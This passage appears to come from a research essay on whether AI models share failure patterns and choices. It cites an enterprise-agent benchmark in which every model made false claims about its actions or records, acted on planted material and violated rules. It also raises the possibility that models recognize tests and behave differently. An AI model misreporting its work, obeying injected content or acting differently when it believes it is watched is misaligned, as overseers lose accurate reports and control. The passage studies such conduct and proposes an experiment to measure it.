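Overall rates do not show whether models break rules in the same situations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B each broke rules in 35 of 80 runs. Those could be the same 35 runs, or the two sets could have none in common. If the failures were unrelated, about 15 would coincide. Researchers would have to compare the models task by task to measure how often their failures overlap.

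*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers 19 models working with simulated business software. The four best violated a rule in 22% to 24% of runs and the worst in 55%. Every model made some false claims about its actions or records and acted on material that the testers had planted. Models from all the companies showed the same kinds of failure, but at different rates. Both tests also concern conduct that is plainly wrong, so they provide little evidence about choices on which reasonable people differ.

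Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied contestable choices in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using models to generate more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a confident promise, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut computing costs by half. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied, and another model scored each reply on how strongly it favored each value.

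At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests. Some disagreement is easy to find because 12 models form 66 pairs. If each pair differed only 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 74% of requests would still produce at least one disagreement, which is close to the observed share. Most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter of the total, and this figure is more informative. These requests were newly written, so the result favors the prediction that choices vary when there is no stock answer. However, the researchers designed the requests to be divisive, and they did not collect answers from people, which might have varied more.

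### How unfamiliar the tests are

Most of these situations are unusual for a person but not for a language model. Jensen and colleagues based their nuclear scenarios partly on published scholarship and records of past crises, and models were probably trained on much of both. In a sample of explanations, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such tests show how models apply familiar ideas to new details, but they offer less evidence about how models would respond to an event for which no literature exists.

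An invented scenario has no real stakes, and a model may recognize it as a test. If several models do, they might all give the answer they associate with good behavior and so look more alike than they are in use. They might also treat a wargame as a game and play to win, which could help explain why Payne's models never made a concession. Neither possibility shows whether the models would behave more or less alike in real emergencies.

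Human comparisons are the scarcest part of the evidence, because none of these studies tested several companies' models against several human groups in the same roles. A study of uniformity has to measure how much people disagree, and Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their nuclear scenarios. They had not done so because experts disagree sharply, so a fair baseline would need many of them.

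### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need perhaps 100 new scenarios with no correct answer. People would write them without help from a language model and keep them off the internet until the test was over. Each would have a familiar counterpart with the same trade-off. The counterpart to the choice about the dams, for example, could be whether to close an airport before a snowstorm. If the pairs of models that agree most on the familiar scenarios also agree most on the new ones, that would support the premise that dispositions carry over.

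One model from each of twelve companies would contribute one reply per scenario, drawn at random from several. For the human baseline, a computer would repeatedly draw groups of twelve from a few hundred people with relevant experience. Models and people would get the same briefing and answer in their own words. Coders would group the answers by the action proposed, without knowing which came from models. The models and the people would also answer a few factual questions, so that the researchers could check whether matching choices came from the same factual mistake.

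The instructions should vary too. All twelve respondents would work under the same instructions in one condition, while in another each would have instructions from a different organization, with its own priorities and documents. Some scenarios would be presented as exercises and others would be included in ordinary work requests, to check whether recognizing a test changes the result.

The main measure would be the chance that two respondents choose the same action. The unit of analysis would be the scenario, because the 66 pairs among twelve models share members and so are not independent. Suppose two models choose the same action 50% of the time and two people 40%, and the gap has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across scenarios. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of the average gap would be 30/√100 = 3 points, so a 10-point gap would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

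Each scenario should also come in two versions that differ in one detail, such as a deadline or a single phrase. The researchers could then compare its effect on the models' choices with its effect on people's.

If models matched more often than people under both common and separate instructions, and their choices also shifted together more than people's, the argument would hold for situations of this kind. If they matched more often only under common instructions, the variety of real deployments would offer some protection. If they matched more often than people in the familiar scenarios but not in the new ones, the uniformity would come mainly from stock answers.
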